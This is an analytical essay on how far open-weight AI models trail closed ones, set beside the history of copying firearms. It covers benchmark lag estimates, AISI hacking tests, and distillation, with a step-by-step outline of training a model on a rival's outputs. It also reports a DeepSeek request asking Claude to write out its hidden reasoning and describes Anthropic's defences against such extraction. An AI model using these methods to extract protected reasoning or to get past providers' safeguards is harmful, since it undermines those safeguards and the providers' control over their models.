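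AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks and because a stall could mean either that the model lacked the hacking skill for one step or that it lost track of a long plan.

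AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models from most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. But two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will match them as quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but that the strongest closed American models were still well ahead. Both assessments can be right, because GLM-5.2 could have reached the closed models' February level four months late and still be far behind their June level.

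In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. It had earlier found a lag of about seven months on a test unrelated to security, which asked models about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on that test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

The measured lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, depends heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found it only 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap in his data. On AISI's short hacking tasks it was five months behind. In the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when new. On tasks that both solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task at list prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a customer who cares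 about price may not consider V4 Pro behind at all.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers can see the test questions. Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar problems. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones. In 2026 the gap was roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so estimates of the lag based mostly on public tests are probably too short. Epoch AI also notes that leading firms do not always release their best models, which is another reason to think its figure is too low.

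Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. Testers may use an open model run by a company that did not make it, and a mistake in that company's set-up can lower the score unnoticed. Private tests are more exposed to this because their owners avoid sending secret questions to the developer. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models it tested, and it thinks its set-up slightly understated what those models can do. The true gap may therefore be smaller than the eight to ten months measured on private tests, though it is probably larger than the public figure.

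The choice of index also affects the results. yaroslavvb applied the June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index to every model back to 2023. That version relies on hard modern tests, on which the old models all score so low that their order is partly chance. He had to remove one model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above stronger models of its time. *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, a reply to an earlier chart based on that index, repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's index and gets a visibly different curve. Its author prefers Epoch AI's index because it uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

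Changes to an index can also affect the size of the measured lead. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Artificial Analysis had changed its methodology in recent weeks, and that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. The best closed model's lead over the best open one rose from 9 points in June to 18 in November, but the two figures come from different sets of tests, so they don't show that the gap doubled. Stronger American releases also contributed to the increase.

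Two comparisons disagree about whether one gap ever closed. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely known "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) count DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 as matching it after 8.5 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) uses WeirdML, Håvard Tveit Ihle's benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code. There, the same R1 was still behind OpenAI's o1, and no open model had caught up after 11 months. Cloutier and colleagues used well-known tests that developers were aiming at, including competition mathematics and expert multiple-choice questions. Few developers would have been aiming at WeirdML.

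Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and, instead of using a single index, choose benchmarks that people cared about in each. They then time how long an open model took to match the closed model that started the era, and conclude that this time halves with each era. It took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, and in the next era Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

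The halving is a weak result because there are only three eras, and the lag in the third depends on which closed model is taken to have opened it. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. An open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so by that measure the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is much less than a halving. The researchers also say that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. In the terms used for guns, Kimi K3 might have reached the stage of a first working copy with no lag and still be behind in effective use.

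Open-weight models used to lag further behind. On WeirdML, they took more than a year to match GPT-4, which Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024. The exact lag depends on whether it is counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023 or from June, the date of the earliest version that could take the test. In yaroslavvb's data, the widest gap was 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. These figures are poor evidence about the present because there were few serious open-weight developers in those years.

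### The claim that the gap is heading for nine months

Late in 2026 several reports suggested that the lead was growing again. Tom's Hardware cited Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and wrote that the gap could grow to nine months if American firms' defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further. It did not say who had produced the nine-month figure. As support it cited Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which it described as a gap in "intelligence", although Epoch AI had measured only hacking ability.

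*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but might now take until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot released its last three major models about six months apart, but it expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. One source thought its next flagship might arrive around the middle of 2027.

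A longer interval between releases lengthens the average lag even if each new model is as good as it would have been. On an average day, a developer that releases every six months is three months past its last release, and one that releases every twelve months is six months past. Going from six-month to twelve-month releases therefore adds three months, which would turn a six-month lag into nine. But that is one developer's lag, and the national lag depends on whichever Chinese model is best at the time. DeepSeek or Alibaba could fill the gap, and Zhipu itself released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

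Estimates from around the start of December were below nine months. 80,000 Hours reported that China's best models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by ChinaTalk, put the lag at six to seven months. It also estimated that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow closely behind American laboratories, a situation nobody has observed. The December figures are much closer to the six months Epoch AI would have reported in May under its stricter rule than to the four months it did report, so the overall lag may have changed little during the year.

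| Period | Source | What was compared | Lag | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 – October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | 3.5 months on average | Interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3 |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–10 months | Internal tests |
| January – May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average; 6 by the strict rule | Mostly public tests |
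| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | Measured at one release |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months | Few long tests |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first models of the latest era | 4.8–6 months | Depends on the model chosen |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months | One narrow skill |
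| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months | One type of skill |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months | A conditional forecast |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months | Mix of tests |
| December 2026 | ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models | 6–7 months | An overall estimate |

### Months and points

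Epoch AI's two figures for the lead in early 2026, four months and 8 points, seem to contradict each other. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026. If OpenAI took that long to gain 8 points, a follower 8 points behind ought to be more than eight months behind.

Part of the explanation is how Epoch AI measures the lag. It counts from the last date on which closed models were not significantly better than the follower, rather than from the date when one first reached the follower's level. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index, and the closed frontier stayed at about that level for more than three months (GPT-5.1, in November, scored no higher) until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. An open model that matched GPT-5 on the day GPT-5.5 came out would therefore be counted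 as about five months behind, and the three months without progress at the frontier would be left out.

The five-percent rule shortens the lag again. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might beat Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at 153.7, in one draw out of twenty. If it did, the lag would be measured from February 2026, when stronger closed models arrived, and would be two and a half months on the day of Kimi K2.6's release. Over the whole period, the rule shortens the average lag by two months. The gap in points makes no allowance for the margin of error because it is the difference between the two best scores each day.

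Gaining the same number of points can also take very different amounts of time. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared its average gap of 7 points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new test results come in, so gaps can change. In the October 2025 edition, o3 scored about 144, 6 points below GPT-5. By May 2026, its score was about 147, less than 3 points below GPT-5's.

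An AI lead can be measured in months of lag or in points of performance. Someone who has to secure a bank's computers before criminals can download today's best hacking model needs the lag in months, and AISI treats the lag as this sort of preparation time. Someone who wants to know how much better the leader's model is today needs the performance gap. The argument that a short lead cannot be decisive infers the performance gap from the lag, which requires knowing how fast the leader is improving.

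### A lag and the pace of improvement

Suppose that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, doubles every four months. A follower whose lag is L months then stands at this fraction of the leader's level, where T is the doubling time in months:

follower ÷ leader = 2^(−L/T)

With a doubling time of four months (T = 4), a follower four months behind is at half the leader's level, one seven months behind is at 1/3.4, and one nine months behind is at 1/4.8. If the leader's model could handle a 20-hour task, these followers' models could handle tasks of about 10, 6 and 4 hours. With slower progress, the same lags would leave followers much closer to the leader.

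| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 67% | 79% |
| 7 months | 30% | 50% | 67% |
| 9 months | 21% | 41% | 59% |

Nobody measured how fast the matchlock improved, but it changed slowly enough that Japanese smiths still made it three centuries after they first copied it. If its performance doubled every hundred years, which is a generous assumption, a gunsmith twenty years behind would have made guns 87 percent as good as the newest ones. At that rate, a gunsmith would have had to be 175 years behind to trail by as much as an AI developer who is seven months behind. For a twenty-year lag to leave the gunsmith that far behind, the matchlock's performance would have had to double about every eleven years.

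This comparison applies only to followers that already have the technology. A figure like 87 percent doesn't apply to the Korean soldiers who fought Japanese muskets with flails and arrows in 1592, although Korea had owned matchlocks for three years. In most of the long lags in the firearm record, one side had no guns or kept them in storage. Today's AI followers all have working models, so the fair comparison is with a smith who made slightly outdated guns.

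The length of the tasks a model can complete is also only a rough guide to how useful it is. A model that can handle 10-hour tasks may do nearly everything its owner wants, or it may stall at the one step that matters, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulated network. A model that lags behind can also still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which lags by six to seven months in hacking, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

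Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading closed developers released a new model every 213 days in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. A follower four months behind was less than one release behind in the first era and more than two behind in the third. A follower's lag can therefore shrink in months while the gap in capability between its models and the leader's grows.

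The argument that AI leads will be short is correct in calendar time, since seven months is shorter than nearly every lag in the firearm record. But at a four-month doubling time, that lead represents more improvement than a matchlock maker could have achieved in a lifetime.

The leader also partly controls the pace of improvement. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap between the United States and China if American developers slowed down. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight for everyone and the lag stayed at seven months, the follower would move from 30 to 55 percent of the leader's level. If only the leader slowed, the follower would catch up unless its own progress depended on the leader's. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers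 and data from what it gets from the United States, and they say distillation deserves the most attention.

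## Learning from the product: captured guns and model outputs

How quickly a follower can copy a gun or an AI model depends on how much the finished product reveals about how it was made. A smith with a captured musket can measure the barrel, take the lock apart and fire the gun at a target, but he cannot see how hot the iron was when the maker welded it or how many barrels burst before one held. A developer studying a rival's closed AI model has even less to go on, because the weights stay on the rival's computers and a customer sees only the model's outputs.

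### The open end of the barrel

MLIT's *Lock, Stock, and Barrel* describes how craftsmen divided the work on a Japanese matchlock. A blacksmith forged the barrel around a hardened iron rod, a woodworker carved the stock, and a third craftsman made the lock. When the smith pulled out the rod, he had a tube open at both ends. The rear end had to withstand the powder exploding a few inches from the shooter's face, and the owner had to be able to open it for cleaning.

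European gunmakers closed the breech end of the barrel with a screw plug. A smith can file the thread on the outside of a plug by hand, but making the matching thread inside a narrow barrel takes a special cutting tool or a technique such as hammering the hot barrel around a finished screw. Japanese metalworkers had hardly used screws before European guns arrived.

Bunshi's 1606 account is vaguer about the problem than the later story. In Murai's translation, the copies looked very much like the originals, but the smiths "did not know how to close one end". The next year, traders landed at Kumano bay on the same island with a blacksmith among them, whom Tokitaka regarded as a gift from heaven. A retainer learned the method from the blacksmith "after some time". Bunshi doesn't mention a screw or anything given in return. The exchange comes from a legend, which MLIT retells, that the swordsmith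 Yaita Kinbei married his daughter Wakasa to one of the Portuguese in return for the secret of threading the breech.

The account of a foreign teacher has better support than the story of the daughter. Zheng Shungong, a Chinese writer whose 1565 book Murai also uses to trace Wang Zhi's voyages, wrote that Portuguese traders first taught the people of Tanegashima to make handguns. He wrote four decades before Bunshi, and not for the family that owned the guns. MLIT's page on gunmaking doesn't mention a teacher and describes the swordsmiths recreating the guns from two examples in less than a year. If Zheng and Bunshi are right, skilled ironworkers studied two complete guns for months and still needed someone to show them the last step.

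Bunshi does not explain why the smiths could not work out from the guns how the plug was fitted. Perhaps nobody dared to force the plug out of a gun that Tokitaka treasured and polished every morning, in which case fear of damaging it limited what the smiths could learn.

### Chinese and Korean copies

The Ming had an easier time with the light cannon they called *folangji*, or "Frankish guns", after their name for the Portuguese. The gunner packed powder and shot into a separate metal chamber shaped like a beer mug, then wedged it into the rear of the barrel. A crew could load several chambers in advance and so fire quickly. Ming forces captured some of these guns in sea fights off Guangdong in 1521 and 1522, and by 1524 a government workshop in Nanjing was making its own.

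The gun worked even when it was poorly made, though a badly fitted chamber leaked gas and reduced its range. The Chinese founders relied on defectors as well as captured guns. A local official had persuaded two Chinese men who served with the Portuguese to change sides, and they knew how to cast the guns and mix the powder.

A century later, Ming founders copied a much heavier European cannon that loaded from the muzzle. In the early 1620s, officials in Guangdong raised several dozen of these guns from European wrecks, probably including the English ship *Unicorn*, which sank in 1620. Compared with most Chinese cannon, they were longer for their bore and much thicker at the rear, where the pressure was highest. Founders could measure those proportions and were soon casting copies. They later made some guns with an iron core inside a bronze outer layer, which saved expensive bronze. But examining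 a salvaged gun did not teach anyone how to hit a distant target. European gunners set the angle of the barrel with a quadrant, and the court brought in gunners from the Portuguese settlement at Macau to teach the method.

The Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin captured many muskets in his battles against the Japanese fleet. In 1593 he reported to the king that Korean handguns hit less hard because their barrels were short and their bores shallow. His officer Chŏng Sa-jun and a few smiths, some of them slaves, had developed a copy with a forged iron barrel. Yi judged that it shot as hard as a Japanese musket, though the part that lit the powder was still slightly different. He sent samples to court and asked for other provinces to make them.

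Yi's men could learn much more from a captured Japanese gun than from seeing one in battle, because they could put it beside a Korean gun, find the feature that mattered, build a copy and fire all three. The Japanese guns were descended from the copies made on Tanegashima, but the Koreans learned as much from them as they would have from an imported gun.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share information, calls distillation authorised when it happens inside one company or under a licence that permits it, and adversarial otherwise.

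A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can read all these probabilities and train the student to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average D over a very large number of passages.

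Suppose a sentence begins "The smith closed the", and the teacher gives 70 percent to "breech", 20 percent to "barrel" and 10 percent to "door". If the student gives them 40, 40 and 20 percent, D is 0.18 (using natural logarithms). From this one step, the student learns that "breech" is the most likely word and that "barrel" is twice as likely as "door".

Closed providers return text and, at most, a few of the probabilities. A copier who asks once might see only "breech". If it asks many times, the answers will appear in roughly the teacher's proportions, and training on enough of them has the same effect as minimising D. This is one reason why copiers collect so many answers. With text alone, the procedure usually goes like this:

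1. Write or collect questions that call for the skill the student lacks.
2. Send them to the teacher and store its answers.
3. Discard the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the sums.
4. Continue the student's training on the answers that are left, so that it becomes more likely to write answers like them.

The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's work, which is closer to having the foreign blacksmith at the forge than to having his gun. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The student may then find solutions that the teacher never wrote.

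OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the reasoning a model writes before it answers can contain information that the final answer omits, which makes it especially valuable for training another model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide most of it from customers. A copier who has only the answers is much like the smiths on Tanegashima, who could reproduce only the outside of the gun.

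### From copying style to copying ability

In 2023, training on another model's answers seemed to copy little more than its style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but on tests of ability the imitations closed little of the gap, except on tasks that appeared often in the training data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that using a better base model would help more than collecting more answers.

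Later experiments used better base models and training answers that included the reasoning. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model scored above OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics, partly because they made it think for longer.

DeepSeek's report on R1 compares two ways of training the same model of 32 billion weights. The version trained on R1's written reasoning solved 73 percent of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam, while the version trained by trial and error, without R1's help, solved 47 percent. Learning from R1 produced a large gain, though DeepSeek owned R1 and could read everything it wrote.

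These results undercut the 2023 study less than they seem to. A thousand worked problems cannot contain much mathematics, so the student model must already have known most of what it needed and learned from the examples how to use it. Likewise, the Tanegashima smiths had spent their lives working iron before anyone showed them how to close a barrel. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". They can be massive when a laboratory lacks its own full training process for a skill, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

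### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each share below is one developer's total divided by the sum of the three.

| Developer | Exchanges | Share | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
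|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning; grading of its own model's attempts; safe rewrites of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and the use of tools over many steps |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. In one request, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. The result would partly replace the reasoning that Anthropic hides. In a later phase, Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

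Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Since MiniMax could start collecting outputs from a new model in about a day, most of any remaining lag must come from training its own model on them, testing it and releasing it.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copiers gained. DeepSeek's campaign was far smaller than MiniMax's, but it was still 150 times as large as the set of examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used. Anthropic did not estimate how much any of the three developers' models improved.

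Anthropic is also the main source of evidence for its own accusations. It said it had identified each developer "with high confidence" from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but its post did not include the underlying records. Other American firms made similar complaints the same month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models, and that Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

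Some of the response was unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a fair point about Anthropic's right to complain, but it doesn't affect whether the three developers did what Anthropic described.

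### What Chinese documents show

Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models comes from their own papers. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

The clearest case is a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

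In 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic method, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on the plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was economic, since a team pays once for an expensive answer and can reuse it many times.

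The review shows that the practice is widespread and that many of its users do not hide it. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. But these papers mostly describe smaller or specialised models learning from American models that were no longer the newest. They provide little evidence of how much the leading Chinese models learned from Claude or GPT.

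### The case of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched rapidly between ways of reaching American models. Moonshot had not responded publicly at the time.

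Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. If he meant patterns that a developer had deliberately planted in its model's text, they would be strong evidence that the Chinese models had been trained on that text. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That would be weaker evidence, because people have posted a great deal of Claude's writing online and a model can pick up the name from ordinary web pages.

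Applying the forum's distinction between authorised and adversarial use to such a case requires evidence of what Moonshot trained on. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, said that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Others doubted that Fable could have been the main source, because Kimi K3 launched so soon after it.

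The objection about timing is partly right. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the early training of a model that size takes too long to have started after Fable came out. But developers teach skills such as coding largely in the last stages of training, and MiniMax's switch suggests that a lab could begin using a new teacher model almost at once. Fable could therefore have improved Kimi K3 without being the main reason for its strength.

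### How much of the narrowed gap distillation explains

A US official who knew about the government's talks with Chinese regulators told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In the talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

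Other American critics claim less than the official did. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower", which assumes the country would be a fast follower anyway. Just Security's article supports sanctions but concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

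Neither side's officials gave Reuters a figure in months, but two forecasts from late 2026 imply one. ChinaTalk estimated that the lag would grow by about seven months if China could not follow closely behind American laboratories. That is better read as an upper limit on the effect of distillation, because a close follower also learns from published research and from seeing which ideas work. Tom's Hardware's forecast of a nine-month lag under stronger American defences implies that the lag would grow by only two or three months. Both figures are differences between guesses, but they give a rough range.

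Hacking ability offers a partial check on how much of a lead distillation removes. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that, according to Anthropic, Zhipu extracted hacking skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. If distillation removed most of a lead, a skill the copier targeted should show a shorter lag than other skills. But GLM-5.3's lag on Epoch AI's hacking index is no shorter than most estimates of the general lag. Without distillation, though, the model might have been a year behind.

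The word "main" therefore goes beyond the public evidence. It is much easier to believe that Chinese developers gained something, since MiniMax would have had little reason to collect 13 million answers that did not help. Anthropic also has a policy interest in how large people think the gain was. It argued in February that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that chip export controls have failed.

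### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced on 12 October that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. The methods mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it replies. Anthropic encrypts the full version so that customers cannot read it. According to Anthropic's help pages, on several of the newest models only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can have Claude read it again.

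Anthropic also stopped older Claude models from reading the thinking of newer ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Otherwise a distiller could pass the encrypted text to an older model with weaker protections and try to make it repeat the contents. Anthropic also uses two classifiers, smaller programs trained to recognise requests meant to make Claude reveal its reasoning. It told customers that fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests would trigger them, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

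Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. Because of these measures, Anthropic lost trillions of tokens (pieces of text) of paid traffic, and some developers had to rewrite software that used Claude. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company admits it does not know how long the defences will hold.

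OpenAI reported a similar result from its own test, in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced in answer to an earlier question. They succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Neither company's figures come from an independent audit. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic counts only what distillers take from its own service, so the distillers may have moved to another company's model. Even a reduction of 90 to 99 percent, applied to the 16 million exchanges of February, would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The lower number is slightly more than DeepSeek's whole campaign and about 15 times the number of examples the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used. The comparison is rough because the October figure counts reasoning text rather than exchanges, but it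 suggests that the defences will hurt a developer that needs huge quantities more than one that chooses its questions well.

The defences also do little to protect the answers themselves, which Anthropic has to show its customers. As long as anyone can buy those answers, a rival can too, perhaps through a reseller, and learn what it can from them without seeing the reasoning.

### What the copier keeps

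A captured gun remains available to study. A smith could have taken apart one of the matchlocks in Korea's armoury at any time before the Japanese invasion. A distiller, however, loses access to a closed model when the provider bans its accounts. It still has the answers it stored, and a student model trained on them keeps what it learned, but the distiller can't get new answers to address weaknesses it later finds in the student.

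The copier also learns different things from a captured gun than from model outputs. Yi Sun-sin's men could see that the Japanese barrel was longer and could explain why that mattered, which helped them design later guns as well as copy the captured one. A distiller gets examples of good work, but the answers do not show how the teacher's developers trained it. The distiller may have to collect more answers to match the next model, and the Shanghai researchers warned about this dependence.

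Still, copying does not have to lead to dependence. Japanese gunmakers also began by copying, but MLIT notes that they soon added their own variations and improvements. Chinese developers publish new methods, and the researchers who defended Kimi K3 pointed to some of them. A developer with its own ideas can use distillation to fill in the skills it lacks.

Even a skilled distiller has to wait for the leader to release a model, because a model kept inside the company produces no answers for outsiders to collect. Gunsmiths also could not copy a gun that had never left its workshop, but guns changed so slowly that the delay mattered little. Suppose a distiller takes four months to turn a new model's answers into a student that equals its teacher. If task length doubles every four months, the finished student will be only half as capable as the leader's newest model on that measure.

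An open-weight model is much closer to a captured gun than a chatbot is. Its holder can keep it forever, ask it any number of questions and see the probability it gives every possible next token, so a student model can be trained on those probabilities as well as on text. But the leading American developers don't release the weights of their best models, so a rival that wants to study them would have to steal them or find someone willing to hand them over.

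## Hiring those who know how: gunfounders and AI researchers

A follower that cannot learn enough from the finished product can hire someone who helped make it. The smiths of Tanegashima needed a foreign blacksmith to show them how to close a barrel, and AI companies now pay very large sums for people who have trained a leading model. The argument that AI leads will be short assumes that hiring spreads know-how at least as fast now as it did for guns. Whether it does depends on how much know-how one person can take from one employer to another.

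### What written instructions leave out

Much of what an experienced maker brings is tacit knowledge. Collins (2001), a sociologist of science, defines it as knowledge that scientists can pass on in person but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. This includes both skills that are hard to put into words and skills that nobody has bothered, or wanted, to write down.

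His best-known evidence concerns a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had telephoned or visited one with a working laser, or taken on someone from it. Only four of the 12 main links involved a person moving for a long time, so the laboratories passed on most of the skill through visits and calls.

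The details that visitors missed were sometimes trivial. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely. It could not, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than hard to express. A Canadian scientist told Collins that he and his colleagues always published enough to prove they had done the work but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

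The study covers a handful of laboratories and a device whose makers did not fully understand it, so the lesson may be weaker for mature technologies. A British and a French laboratory reached a more advanced design within six months of the Canadians, apparently on their own. But a lack of contact can cause much longer delays. Western physicists took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, partly because they lacked the Russians' technique for hanging the crystal. A Glasgow group succeeded after visiting Moscow and hosting a Russian colleague.

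Casting cannon was at least as unpredictable. Babur's memoirs, quoted in *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008), describe how his founder, Ali Quli, cast a big gun at Agra. Eight furnaces fed the mould, but the metal stopped running before the mould was full. Ali Quli was about to throw himself into the molten bronze when Babur calmed him. The barrel turned out flawless. Another of Ali Quli's cannon shattered on its first firing.

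### Orban and the walls of Constantinople

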